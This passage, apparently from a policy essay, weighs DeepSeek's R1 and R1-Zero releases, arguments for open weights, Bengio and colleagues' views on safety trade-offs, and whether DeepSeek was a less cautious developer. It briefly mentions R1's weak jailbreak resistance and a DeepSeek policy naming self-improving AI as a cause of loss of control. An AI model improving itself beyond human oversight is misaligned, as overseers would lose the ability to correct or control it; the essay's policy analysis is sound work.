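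A reader on the forum LessWrong raised another objection in a discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asking whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero. The team behind the ARC-AGI puzzles considered R1-Zero more important than R1. R1-Zero matters for proliferation because its training needed no collection of worked solutions, which removed one obstacle for a team with few staff and no stronger model to copy. Such a team would still need a strong base model.

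### The case that openness helps defenders

DeepSeek argued for open weights in a policy it posted and withdrew in December 2026. According to 刘, the company says that open weights support research and economic innovation, make AI more transparent and strengthen society's defences. The newsletter AI Proem adds the political argument that if a few closed laboratories control the most capable systems, open models are a check on their power.

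Bengio and colleagues accept several of these benefits. More people can test an open model, so they are more likely to find its flaws. Groups with little money can adapt it to languages and tasks that large companies neglect.

R1 is good evidence that publishing methods and weights benefits research, because it allowed outsiders to do work that would have been impossible with o1. Liu and colleagues could find the length bias in GRPO and look for reflection in V3's base model because DeepSeek had published the formula and the weights. CAISI could trace DeepSeek's political bias to the weights by running the models itself.

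Publication can spread safety methods too. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training text can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added later, although it may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI used some of the published protective techniques for its open gpt-oss models. If developers generally kept their methods secret, these techniques would also spread more slowly.

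Finding a flaw in an open model doesn't fix the copies that people already have. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Researchers have documented many discoveries that openness made possible, but nobody has measured whether defenders gained more from R1 than attackers did.

Most of these benefits also don't require making everything public. A developer could give outside evaluators full access before release, or release the model to a small group of users first, two options that Bengio and colleagues describe. Either would allow much of the testing without making the weights impossible to recall, but would do less than a public release for small developers and for people worried about concentrated power.

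### Whether DeepSeek was a "less cautious" developer

The description fits DeepSeek well in January 2025. It released R1 with weak resistance to jailbreaks and no published safety tests, weeks after promising more openness about safety. ChinaTalk also points out that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting of 2026. That is weaker evidence, because investors asked the questions, and none of the 13 that The Low Down published is about safety.

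Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek wanted each new model above all to help build the next one, and that this was the fastest route to more general AI. The company's December policy lists models that improve other AI systems on their own as a possible cause of loss of control. Liang said that DeepSeek's AI still worked only alongside people, so his goal doesn't conflict with the policy yet, but the company is aiming for something close to a danger it recognises.

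By late 2026 DeepSeek had paid for an outside evaluation and written rules that could stop a release, so the label fits less well. Other developers have gone further in at least one respect. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention conditions for release but no similar delay to training.

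If DeepSeek was less cautious than OpenAI in 2024, an advanced method had reached a less cautious developer before the R1 paper was published. OpenAI had withheld both o1's training method and its weights. DeepSeek had only o1's published results, whatever it could learn from using OpenAI's products, and its own earlier research.
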